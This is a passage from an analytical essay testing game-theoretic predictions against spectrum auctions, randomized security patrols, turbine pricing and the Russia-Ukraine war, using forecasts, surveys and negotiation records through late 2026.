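Klemperer is not a neutral judge of the British auction, but he correctly predicted in the Dutch press, before the Netherlands held its own sale, that very few newcomers would enter. The country had five licences and five existing operators. Only one newcomer entered, and it stopped bidding after a rival threatened to sue it for damages if it continued. The government had expected almost 10 billion euros and got less than 3 billion. Denmark also had equal numbers of operators and licences in 2001, but it took his reasoning seriously and used sealed bids. A newcomer won a licence, and the sale raised 95 euros per head, almost double what most analysts had expected by then.

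The theory was much less exact about what individual firms would do. Germany sold twelve blocks of spectrum, and each winner could take two or three. Once six firms remained, the two largest could either settle for two blocks each and end the auction cheaply, or keep bidding until a weaker firm gave up. Deutsche Telekom instead pushed the price up, then settled for two blocks just as the weaker firms were approaching the price at which they had left the British auction. Klemperer argues that this can't have maximised its expected profit. In a later paper, Klemperer (2002) suggested that firms may have wanted to do well compared with their rivals as well as to make money. The payoffs were therefore uncertain even in an auction, where every bid was a sum of money.

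The firms also learned from the British auction which bidders were strongest. That auction had 13 bidders, and no later one had more than seven. When Austria copied the German format three months later, six firms took two blocks each almost immediately, for less than a sixth of the German price per person. Repetition probably made the firms behave more like the rational players in a model, but it made the same advice less valuable to governments.

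### Patrols that an attacker can watch

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then responds. In the security version, the leader is a defender that has too few guards to cover all its targets and commits to a random schedule. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards will be on a particular day.

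Suppose one patrol team protects an airport terminal and a fuel depot. A successful attack gives the attacker 10 at the terminal or 4 at the depot, and the defender loses the same amount. If the team is there, the attack fails, the attacker gets −2 and the defender loses nothing. Let *c* be the share of days on which the team guards the terminal. The attacker's expected payoffs are

terminal: 10(1 − *c*) − 2*c* = 10 − 12*c*

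depot: 4*c* − 2(1 − *c*) = 6*c* − 2

These are equal at *c* = 2/3. If the team guards the terminal slightly more often than that, the attacker prefers the depot. The depot is unguarded about two-thirds of the time, so the defender's expected loss is about 2.67.

| Schedule | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at the terminal | Depot | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin each day | Terminal | 5 |
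| At the terminal just over two-thirds of days | Depot | 2.67 |

The coin toss does worse than the completely predictable schedule, so randomness alone is not enough. The odds also have to reflect what each target is worth to both sides.

The best schedule also leaves the attacker almost indifferent between the targets, so an attacker who misjudges slightly could choose the terminal, where the expected loss is 3.33. Quantal response, the model of imperfect choice used for the laboratory games, can allow for this. If λ is 1, an attacker facing the two-thirds schedule picks each target about half the time, and the expected loss rises to 3. Guarding the terminal on 72 per cent of days reduces it to about 2.86, a modest gain that depends on knowing λ.

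### What happened when agencies used them

Perrault, Fang and colleagues helped to build many of the game-theoretic systems used to plan patrols, and describe a series of them in *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The first was introduced at Los Angeles airport in 2007. Safety experts there estimated the payoffs, which were ultimately based on how many people an attack on each terminal might kill. Police seized more guns and drugs after they began using the system, and they kept it for ten years. The US Federal Air Marshal Service adopted a related system in 2009.

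The Coast Guard's version, which has scheduled patrols in the port of Boston since 2011, was probably the first in practical use to assume an imperfectly rational attacker. In *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) found in simulations that the Coast Guard's version coped better with real-world uncertainties than one that assumed perfect rationality. The Coast Guard reports that the system eliminated the predictable patterns in its old schedules and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites.

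These results show that the software did what its designers intended, but not that it prevented an attack. Attacks are very rare, and, as *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) points out, researchers can't run controlled experiments on real terrorists. According to the paper, the only system that researchers had truly evaluated in the field was one for catching fare evaders on the Los Angeles Metro.

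The first version of that system failed because officers could rarely complete their schedules. Trains ran late and officers had to deal with medical emergencies, problems unrelated to the passengers' strategy. In a simulation of one line where officers abandoned the schedule after an interruption, a 5 per cent chance of delay at each step raised fare evasion from 11 to 74 per cent. The researchers then wrote a version that gave officers a new schedule on a smartphone after each interruption.

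In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested game-theoretic patrol schedules on 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013. Teams of two officers used these schedules on 11 days, for a total of 855 minutes, and schedules that chose every move with equal probability on the other 10, for 765 minutes. The officers did not know which kind they had. Perrault and colleagues report that officers caught significantly more evaders with the game-theoretic schedules. Officers could override a schedule if they thought another place would be more productive. They did this eight times with the equal-probability schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones, which suggests that the game-theoretic schedules matched their experience.

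The experiment is good evidence that the calculated odds were better than equal odds, but it did not include schedules that officers had planned themselves. It also provides little evidence about how an attacker would respond. Delle Fave and colleagues accept that passengers had too little time to work out the pattern, so the experiment tested a schedule that guarantees a minimum result whatever the passengers do.

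Counting captures has another drawback, because a patrol that deterred every evader would catch nobody. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspection, discusses deterrence and capture separately. It notes that uniformed inspectors discourage opportunists by making detection seem more likely, while plain-clothes inspectors are more likely to catch the people who do evade. The Coast Guard's reports of more illicit activity in ports after it adopted its system are ambiguous for the same reason.

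### Poachers and the limits of the rational attacker

Wildlife parks provide far more data than counter-terrorism. Rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year. For another Ugandan park, Perrault and colleagues first used a behavioural game model to predict where poachers would go. The model gave each square kilometre a value based on features such as animal density and slope. It was only partly successful, because rangers had recorded few snares for the size of the park and often miss them. Machine-learning models that allowed for missed snares predicted better.

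In an eight-month field test, rangers visited 27 areas that a learned model had rated as high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This was mostly a success for the statistical part of the system, which predicts behaviour. The game-theoretic part takes those predictions as given and works out which patrol routes would find the most snares.

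Allowing for attackers' mistakes therefore seems to help defenders, and *Human-Agent Decision-making* also reports experiments in which it improved their results. But the direct comparison for the Boston system came from simulations, and where researchers had many records of real attacks, they did better by learning the attackers' habits than by assuming a formula for their mistakes.

### Turbine makers in the 1950s

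Firms also compete without a government designing the game. Pankaj Ghemawat and Anita McGahan examined prices for large turbine generators in a 1998 study. The firms they studied made the turbines, according to the lecture slides *Relative prices and backlog in the large turbine generator industry*, although Green summarises the study as being about electricity generating companies. Between 1951 and 1963, General Electric had 61 per cent of the American market, Westinghouse 31 and Allis-Chalmers 6.

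The game model implies that the larger firm should charge more than its rival when order books are short. A simple theory based on efficiency implies instead that General Electric, which had the lowest costs, should have undercut its rivals when orders were scarce. Suppose General Electric can build two turbines a year and Westinghouse one, and one buyer arrives each year. If both have empty order books, competition drives the price down to cost. But if General Electric asks for more and lets Westinghouse win the first order, Westinghouse has no spare capacity when the next buyer arrives, and General Electric can charge that buyer the most it will pay.

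Ghemawat and McGahan found that game models explained the historical prices better than analysis that ignored strategy. This was a fairly demanding test, because the model left out General Electric's real cost advantage, which should have favoured the other theory. But it only tested how well the models explained past data. The slides also show that game theory offered several models of the industry, and that facts such as the lack of new entrants helped rule some out.

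Green reports that Ghemawat and McGahan thought game theory was most likely to forecast well when there are few competitors who know each other and deal with each other repeatedly. According to the slides, the firms also had stable roles, and if one raised its price, it was in the other's interest to do the same. We can't tell from one successful case which of these conditions is essential. In *Games Businesses Play*, Ghemawat judged that empirical work on game theory in business strategy had been too limited to force a consensus.

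### Which conditions a war meets

Auctions, patrols and the turbine market had few possible moves, payoffs that somebody could at least estimate, and rules or routines that lasted from one round to the next. A confrontation between two old rivals has some of these features. There may be only two main players, who have studied each other for decades and been through earlier crises.

The rules are the clearest difference. A court could hold the Swiss government to its own auction rules even when they cost it a lot of money, but nobody can reliably force a state to keep a promise to another state. States can also invent new options during a crisis. Bidders sometimes do this too, and the auction's designers had not planned for the Dutch bidder's threat to sue. But that threat still concerned the price of a licence, while a new move in a war can change what the war is about.

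Payoffs are also harder to measure in conflicts between states. Airport experts could rank terminals by the number of people in them, but Japan's leaders in 1941 were worried about national status as well as oil, and nobody has a measure of how much status was worth to them. The models of European Union bargaining relied on experts to estimate the participants' priorities, and most of the models' accuracy seems to have come from those estimates.

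Repetition may be the condition that wars meet least well. The rangers could check their predictions against hundreds of snares, whereas the test period for the civil-war forecasts contained only 11 new wars. Two rivals may have several crises in a generation, but conflict theorists would add that each crisis can bring new leaders, grievances and aims, so the next one is not another round of the same game. The auctions offer some support for this view, because bidders merged or dropped out between rounds, and governments that ignored these changes lost billions.

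Some smaller tasks within a conflict meet the conditions much better. Most of the papers reviewed in *Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021) dealt with sensing, tracking and large sensor networks. An and colleagues mention related games for arms inspections and border patrols. If two sides agree to a ceasefire, the two-target calculation could help inspectors decide how often to visit each weapons depot, provided they can estimate what a successful violation at each would be worth. The mediator would still need other evidence to judge whether either side intends to keep the ceasefire.

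## The war in Ukraine explained both ways

In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine and then supported armed separatists in the east of the country, where fighting continued for eight years. In 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine's borders, and on 24 February 2022 it invaded from several directions, with its main thrust towards Kyiv, the capital. Ukrainian forces stopped the advance, and Russia withdrew from around Kyiv after about five weeks. Negotiators discussed a settlement in Istanbul in March, but the talks broke down that spring. In September Russia announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions, parts of which it did not control. A Ukrainian counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 gained little ground, and the war has since been mostly one of attrition.

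Direct talks resumed in Istanbul in 2025. The latest round, which included the United States, took place in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. Russia and Ukraine agreed on a large exchange of prisoners of war but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). On 7 December a Kremlin spokesman said there were no plans for another round before the end of the year.

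### What people forecast before the invasion

In most published forecasts, experts predicted that Russia would not launch a full-scale invasion. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed prominent forecasts from late 2021 onwards and found that most relied on weighing costs and benefits. Analysts expected an invasion to bring long fighting, a difficult occupation, isolation and heavy sanctions, all of which would weaken President Putin's hold on power. French intelligence reasoned similarly. It thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other ways to topple the government, according to Overt Defense's *French Military Intelligence Chief Reportedly Resigns Over Failure To Predict Russian Invasion* (2022).

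The analysts were right about what Russia would lose by invading. Their mistake does not refute the rationalist theory of war, because they used only half of it. The other half is meant to explain why states fight despite the losses. In Fearon's model, the risk of war depends on what the attacker expects to lose. A forecaster who assumes the Kremlin has estimated its losses accurately will therefore predict peace, even if the Kremlin expects an easy victory.

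American scholars of international relations seem to have been less confident of peace. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked them between mid-December 2021 and the end of January 2022 whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops, or in new parts of Ukraine, within a year. Of the 378 who answered, 56 per cent said yes, 20 per cent said no and 24 per cent did not know. According to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*, only 14 per cent of 905 scholars expected Russia to intervene in a similar poll just before the Crimean operation in 2014. But Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out that the 2021–22 question also covered a small operation, so we can't tell how many of the scholars expected a full-scale invasion.

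Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of an invasion at 35 per cent on 12 December, 52 per cent on 18 January, 65 per cent on 12 February and 89 per cent on 22 February (Metaculus, *Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). Users of a rival site, Manifold, still put it at 36 per cent on 14 February.

People who foresaw the invasion often misjudged the war that followed. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*, written a few days into the war, compares several commentators' predictions. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not try. Richard Hanania put the chance of an invasion at 65 per cent in early February and raised it when it became clear that the United States would not negotiate over NATO's openness to new members. His reasoning about bargaining was good, but he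 also predicted that Ukrainians would not mount an insurgency, partly because they had few children. Metaculus users made a similar mistake. Several days after the invasion, they still gave Kyiv a 69 per cent chance of falling by 1 April.

The American and British intelligence services predicted the invasion from detailed information about the Kremlin's war plans, without needing a theory. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, recounts that other countries' services did not believe them. The American and British prediction is compatible with Gartzke's argument that outsiders can't predict which crises become wars, since he made an exception for outsiders who know what the opponent doesn't. But this success did not extend to predicting the fighting, since important American officials, according to Driedger and Polianskii, overestimated Russia's military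 strength relative to Ukraine's as badly as Russian officials did.

### The case for private information

In *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, İdrisoğlu and Spaniel (2024) argue that the war began because Russia demanded more than Ukraine would concede. Long-standing problems between Russia's civilian leaders and its armed forces had left the army unprepared and the Kremlin unaware of it. Ukraine had reports of these problems and knew more than Russia did about its own willingness to fight.

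This fits the first weeks of the war well, but it stretches the usual idea of private information, because the Kremlin was wrong about its own army. Driedger and Polianskii cite Russian officials who defected and described a culture of telling superiors what they wanted to hear. The error therefore arose inside the Russian state, which the model treats as a unitary actor. A modeller can represent the result as a hypergame, but still has to explain why nobody corrected the mistake.

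The theory also helps to explain why American disclosures didn't prevent the war. Three months before the invasion, the director of the CIA and the American ambassador told Putin's adviser Nikolai Patrushev that they knew of the plans and that the West would respond severely. Massicot (2023), a specialist on the Russian military, recounts that Patrushev did not discuss the invasion, but gave the director the impression that he was confident in Russia's army. Washington then made the plans public. Russia already knew its own intentions, and revealing them could not show the Kremlin how hard Ukrainians would fight or prove that the threatened sanctions would be severe.

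Ukraine may have misjudged Russia too. A senior Ukrainian official quoted in Hvylya's *Don't listen, it's nonsense* recalled that the French and Germans told President Zelensky to ignore the American and British warnings. Three days before the invasion, Ukraine's defence minister still said an attack was not imminent. A government that doubts an attack is coming has less reason to make concessions. But it's unclear whether any concession Ukraine could have survived would have satisfied Putin.

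### The case for a commitment problem

Bradley Smith (2024), in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, argues that an expected shift in power helps explain both Russian and Ukrainian decisions. If Russia expected Ukraine to become stronger, it might prefer to fight while it had the advantage rather than negotiate later from a weaker position. Ukraine had invested heavily in its army after 2014, and Western weapons deliveries increased from the autumn of 2021. Ukraine could have promised not to use its future strength to regain the territory it had lost, but Russia would have had little reason to trust that promise.

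The difficulty with this explanation is whether the shift in power was large and fast enough. NATO had offered Ukraine a path to membership in 2008, but the Biden administration repeatedly ruled out membership before the invasion. Under Powell's condition, the more a war costs, the larger the shift in power has to be to cause it. In the earlier example of a rising state, doubling the cost of war would have prevented it.

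The losses in this war were so heavy that only an enormous growth in Ukrainian power could have justified it, unless Russia expected its losses to be light. The two explanations therefore work better together than alone, since Russia's overconfidence may have made it willing to fight over a fairly modest shift in power.

### A game with three players

*The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War* (Rosa and Benati, 2025) adds the West, meaning the United States and NATO, as a third player. Russia and Ukraine each stand firm or concede, and the West either supports Ukraine or doesn't. Each player ranks the eight possible outcomes from 8 (best) to 1 (worst).

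With the rankings they infer for 2014, Russia stands firm, Ukraine concedes and the West stays out, which is roughly what happened in Crimea. They change all three rankings for 2022. In the new rankings, Ukraine prefers any war to conceding, because it expects conceding to end its independence. The West would rather support Ukraine in a war than watch Russia defeat it. Russia would rather fight an unsupported Ukraine than accept its surrender, because it could use a war to warn other former Soviet republics.

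Ukraine now does better by standing firm whatever the others do, so the remaining game is between Russia and the West. Each cell lists Russia's payoff first.

| | West supports Ukraine | West does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia invades** | 1, 2 | 8, 1 |
| **Russia concedes** | 2, 4 | 3, 6 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the West stays out, Russia invades. If Russia invades, the West supports Ukraine. Russia would then rather concede, but if it concedes, the West would rather stay out. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. Russia invades with probability 2/3 and the West supports Ukraine with probability 5/6.

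Rosa and Benati warn against taking these numbers literally, because the payoffs are only ranks. If the West valued a Russian conquest of an unsupported Ukraine at −7 instead of 1, its ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but the probability of invasion would fall to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Their conclusion that the outcome was unpredictable follows from rankings they chose after the war had begun, so the model is not evidence that nobody could have predicted the invasion.

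Changing the rankings one at a time shows which matter. If only the West's ranking changes, the peaceful outcome of 2014 is still an equilibrium. If only Ukraine's changes, Russia invades for certain and the West stays out. Russia's change doesn't affect whether there is a war, because it concerns a Ukrainian surrender that never happens. In this model, the war depends on Ukrainians coming to prefer fighting to conceding, and conflict theorists have more to say about why people's preferences change in this way.

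### Grievance and solidarity

A conflict theorist would look first for grievances. Putin expressed them in a speech on the day of the invasion, accusing NATO of deception and describing its expansion as a matter of life and death for Russia. But the Russian public does not seem to have demanded war. In a survey of 3,245 Russians in December 2021, only 8 per cent wanted to send troops to fight Ukrainian government forces, according to Good Authority's *Russia may be about to invade Ukraine. Russians don't want it to*. Support for armed intervention had fallen by nearly half since 2016, and was below 10 per cent even among those most nostalgic for the Soviet Union.

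This counts against the view that public hostility pushed Russia into the war. *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk* (Tuncdogan, 2025) argues instead that Putin had spent two decades replacing independent members of the elite with loyal ones. By 2022 few people could stop him from acting on his belief that Ukraine belonged with Russia, or would tell him that the war might go badly. This explains how a leader could start an unpopular and risky war, but not why he chose that moment. Tuncdogan accepts that many equally secure leaders never invade anybody.

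Conflict theory does better at explaining the Ukrainian side. Coser's conditions for an outside threat to unite a group were much closer to being met in 2022, when Russia tried to capture the capital, than in 2014, when it took one region and supported a revolt in part of the east. Anti-Russian feeling in Ukraine had also grown since 2014, and a fair test of Coser's proposition needs this kind of evidence from before the attack. Scholars could therefore have used conflict theory to predict strong resistance, though the confident forecasts of a quick Russian victory suggest that few forecasters did.

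Collins's loops also describe much of what came next. Ukraine obtained weapons from the West, and North Korean soldiers fought for Russia. Russia's announced aims grew from control of Crimea and recognition of the separatist regions to the annexation of two more regions. A game theorist could reply that states naturally seek allies in a war and demand more when they expect to win. An article in Small Wars Journal applies the political scientist Hein Goemans's theory of war termination, which holds that battlefield results change what each side demands. If so, aims should grow after victories and shrink after defeats. But Russia announced the annexations in September 2022, just after a major defeat near Kharkiv. That timing fits the idea that aims harden during a conflict better than it fits Goemans's theory, although Russia may also have hoped to deter further Ukrainian attacks.

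### What Ukrainians would accept

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology has repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether they would accept losing some territory to achieve peace. The figures below come from Re: Russia (2024), Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions*, Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions* and Censor.NET's *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*.

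| Survey | Would accept some losses | Against any losses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 8–10% | Over 80% |
| May 2023 | 8–10% | – |
| May 2024 | 32% | – |
| October 2024 | 32% | 58% |
| February 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| May–June 2025 | 38% | 52% |
| September–October 2025 | 38% | 54% |
| November–December 2025 | 33% | 53% |

Willingness to compromise stayed at or below about 10 per cent for at least a year. If solidarity faded after about three months, as Collins found in the United States after September 2001, we might expect willingness to have risen by the autumn of 2022. Since the attacks continued, this suggests that people were responding to the danger and not only feeling an emotion that fades after a fixed time. Collins could answer that each new attack restarts the three months, or that refusing to give up land is different from the enthusiasm he measured. The first answer would make the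 three-month rule almost impossible to test in a war.

The large rise in Ukrainians' willingness to accept territorial losses between May 2023 and May 2024 could reflect exhaustion. It could also reflect learning, because the failed counteroffensive of 2023 gave Ukrainians a good reason to lower their estimate of how much land they could recover. The later figures fit neither explanation neatly. If the public was growing steadily more exhausted, it should have become more willing to compromise, but the share willing to accept losses fell to 33 per cent at the end of 2025. Most of that fall was matched by a rise in the undecided, so it doesn't show that opposition was hardening. But OSW's *A grim reality and a brighter future* reports that in January 2026, during severe cold and heavy air attacks, nearly two-thirds of Ukrainians said they would endure the war for as long as necessary, a share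 that had been rising since late 2024.

In a survey reported in Bukvy's *New poll reveals 32% of Ukrainians "open to territorial concessions for peace"*, the share willing to give up land ranged only from 30 per cent in central Ukraine to 36 per cent in the south. People far from the front were about as opposed to concessions as people near it, which fits Coser's idea of a threat to the whole group. However, the surveys cover only territory that the Ukrainian government controls, and people may be reluctant to tell a stranger on the telephone that they would give up land in wartime.

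Answers depend more on the wording of the question than on the region. In the survey of November and December 2025, 18 per cent would hand over territory that Ukraine still held, 25 per cent would recognise some regions as Russian, and 39 per cent would freeze the front line without recognition (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*). Weeks later, 40 per cent said they would give up the Donbas, the eastern region that Russia wants, in return for security guarantees (Novinite, *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions*, 2026). In March 2026, 61 per cent supported a deal combining territorial concessions with guarantees, reconstruction and European Union membership by 2027 (bne IntelliNews, *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively*, 2026).

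These questions differ in several ways, so the comparison is rough. But we would expect this increase if many Ukrainians reject concessions partly because they think Russia would attack again. Their resistance to a deal would then come from a commitment problem as well as from anger or attachment to the land, and a believable guarantee might change more minds than another year of hardship.

### Why the talks have not ended the war

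If private information caused the war, fighting should help to end it. Suppose that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 0.1 of what is in dispute, whoever wins, and that Russia puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while Ukraine puts Russia's chance at 0.5. Russia will then insist on at least 0.8 of what is in dispute, and Ukraine will concede at most 0.6. If the fighting convinces both sides that Russia's chance is 0.6, any share for Russia between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than continuing the war.

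The Istanbul talks of 2022 fit this pattern at first. Within five weeks of invading, Russia had learned that Kyiv would not fall, and it was negotiating with the government it had tried to remove. Under the main proposal, Ukraine would stay neutral and out of NATO in return for security guarantees from several powers, including Russia.

The commitment problem better explains why the talks failed. In a later draft, Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, which would have let it veto help for Ukraine if Russia attacked again. Ukraine had also learned from the fighting that it could defeat Russian forces, so it had less reason to accept poor terms.

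Conflict theorists would point to the killings of civilians in Bucha, which became public in early April, after Russian troops had left. The outrage surely made a compromise harder to defend in Ukraine, but negotiators kept exchanging drafts for about two more weeks.

Some scholars predicted early in the war that it would be long. Brussels School's *Bargaining with Blood*, which refers to several weeks of fighting, argued that both sides saw Ukrainian sovereignty as indivisible and thought they had a reasonable chance of winning. The policy brief it summarises, from the Brussels research centre CSDS, predicted that the war would drag on and warned that commitment problems would undermine any ceasefire. This is one of bargaining theory's better results in this war, although the forecast is hard to test because it didn't say how long the war would last.

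After almost five years of war, each side must know much more about the other than it did before the fighting began, so private information is now a weak explanation of why the war continues. The remaining disputes look more like commitment problems, since each side may fear that the other would use a truce to rearm. Early in December 2026, France and the Baltic states called for an immediate ceasefire to start peace talks. The Kremlin had said that it wanted peace and not a temporary truce, according to RBC's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026).

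European governments have prepared a plan to address this problem. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) describes separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, guarantees and European security. Europe would lift sanctions gradually as Russia carried out a peace agreement, and could restore them if Russia broke it. Suppose Russia would gain 30 by breaking the agreement and lose 50 if sanctions were restored. The threat would deter Russia only if it put the chance of renewed sanctions above 60 per cent. Russia has fought under heavy sanctions since 2022, so this threat is unlikely to be enough without other guarantees.

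Prisoner exchanges are easier to agree on because both sides hand people over at about the same time, so neither has to trust the other for long. Even so, Kommersant's *В Кремле не ожидают нового раунда переговоров по Украине до конца года* (2026) reported that by 7 December Russia and Ukraine had not yet carried out the exchange they agreed on in November. Insiders have had trouble forecasting the talks. After the Abu Dhabi round, the Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia said a deal was possible before the end of the year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026).

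### Where the two accounts compete

The two frameworks often explain different parts of this war. Bargaining theory is more useful for explaining why a settlement failed even though both sides would have gained from one, and conflict theory for explaining why so many Ukrainians were willing to fight. The date of each explanation also matters, because anyone writing after February 2022 could choose causes that fit what had already happened.

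| Claim | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An invasion would be very costly for Russia | Before the invasion | Right |
| Russia would therefore not invade | Before the invasion | Wrong |
| The war would drag on, and commitment problems would undermine a ceasefire (CSDS) | Early in the war | Right so far |
| A different logic for describing the conflict could have predicted a stalemate (Kato) | July 2022 | Offered afterwards |
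| Private information caused the invasion (İdrisoğlu and Spaniel) | 2024 | Offered afterwards |
| An expected power shift helped to cause it (Smith) | 2024 | Offered afterwards |
| Changed preferences made the outcome random (Rosa and Benati) | 2025 | Offered afterwards |
| Putin's control of the elite made the risk acceptable (Tuncdogan) | 2025 | Offered afterwards |

The frameworks conflict most directly in how they explain Russia's mistakes. On Fearon's account, the Kremlin lacked information that outsiders mostly lacked too, while on Collins's, its members overrated themselves in ways that calmer observers would have avoided. The evidence on the fighting favours Fearon, because American officials and online forecasters, who were not exposed to flattery inside the Kremlin, also expected Ukraine to do much worse than it did.

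On sanctions, the evidence favours Collins, or at least a theory of biased leaders. Many outside experts predicted severe sanctions, but Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, which promptly froze them. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such measures. Russia had some reason for optimism, because Western governments had largely spared its oil and gas industries after 2014. Records of what Putin's advisers told him about sanctions in the winter of 2021–22 could show whether the Kremlin drew a reasonable conclusion from that experience or ignored warnings it didn't want to hear.
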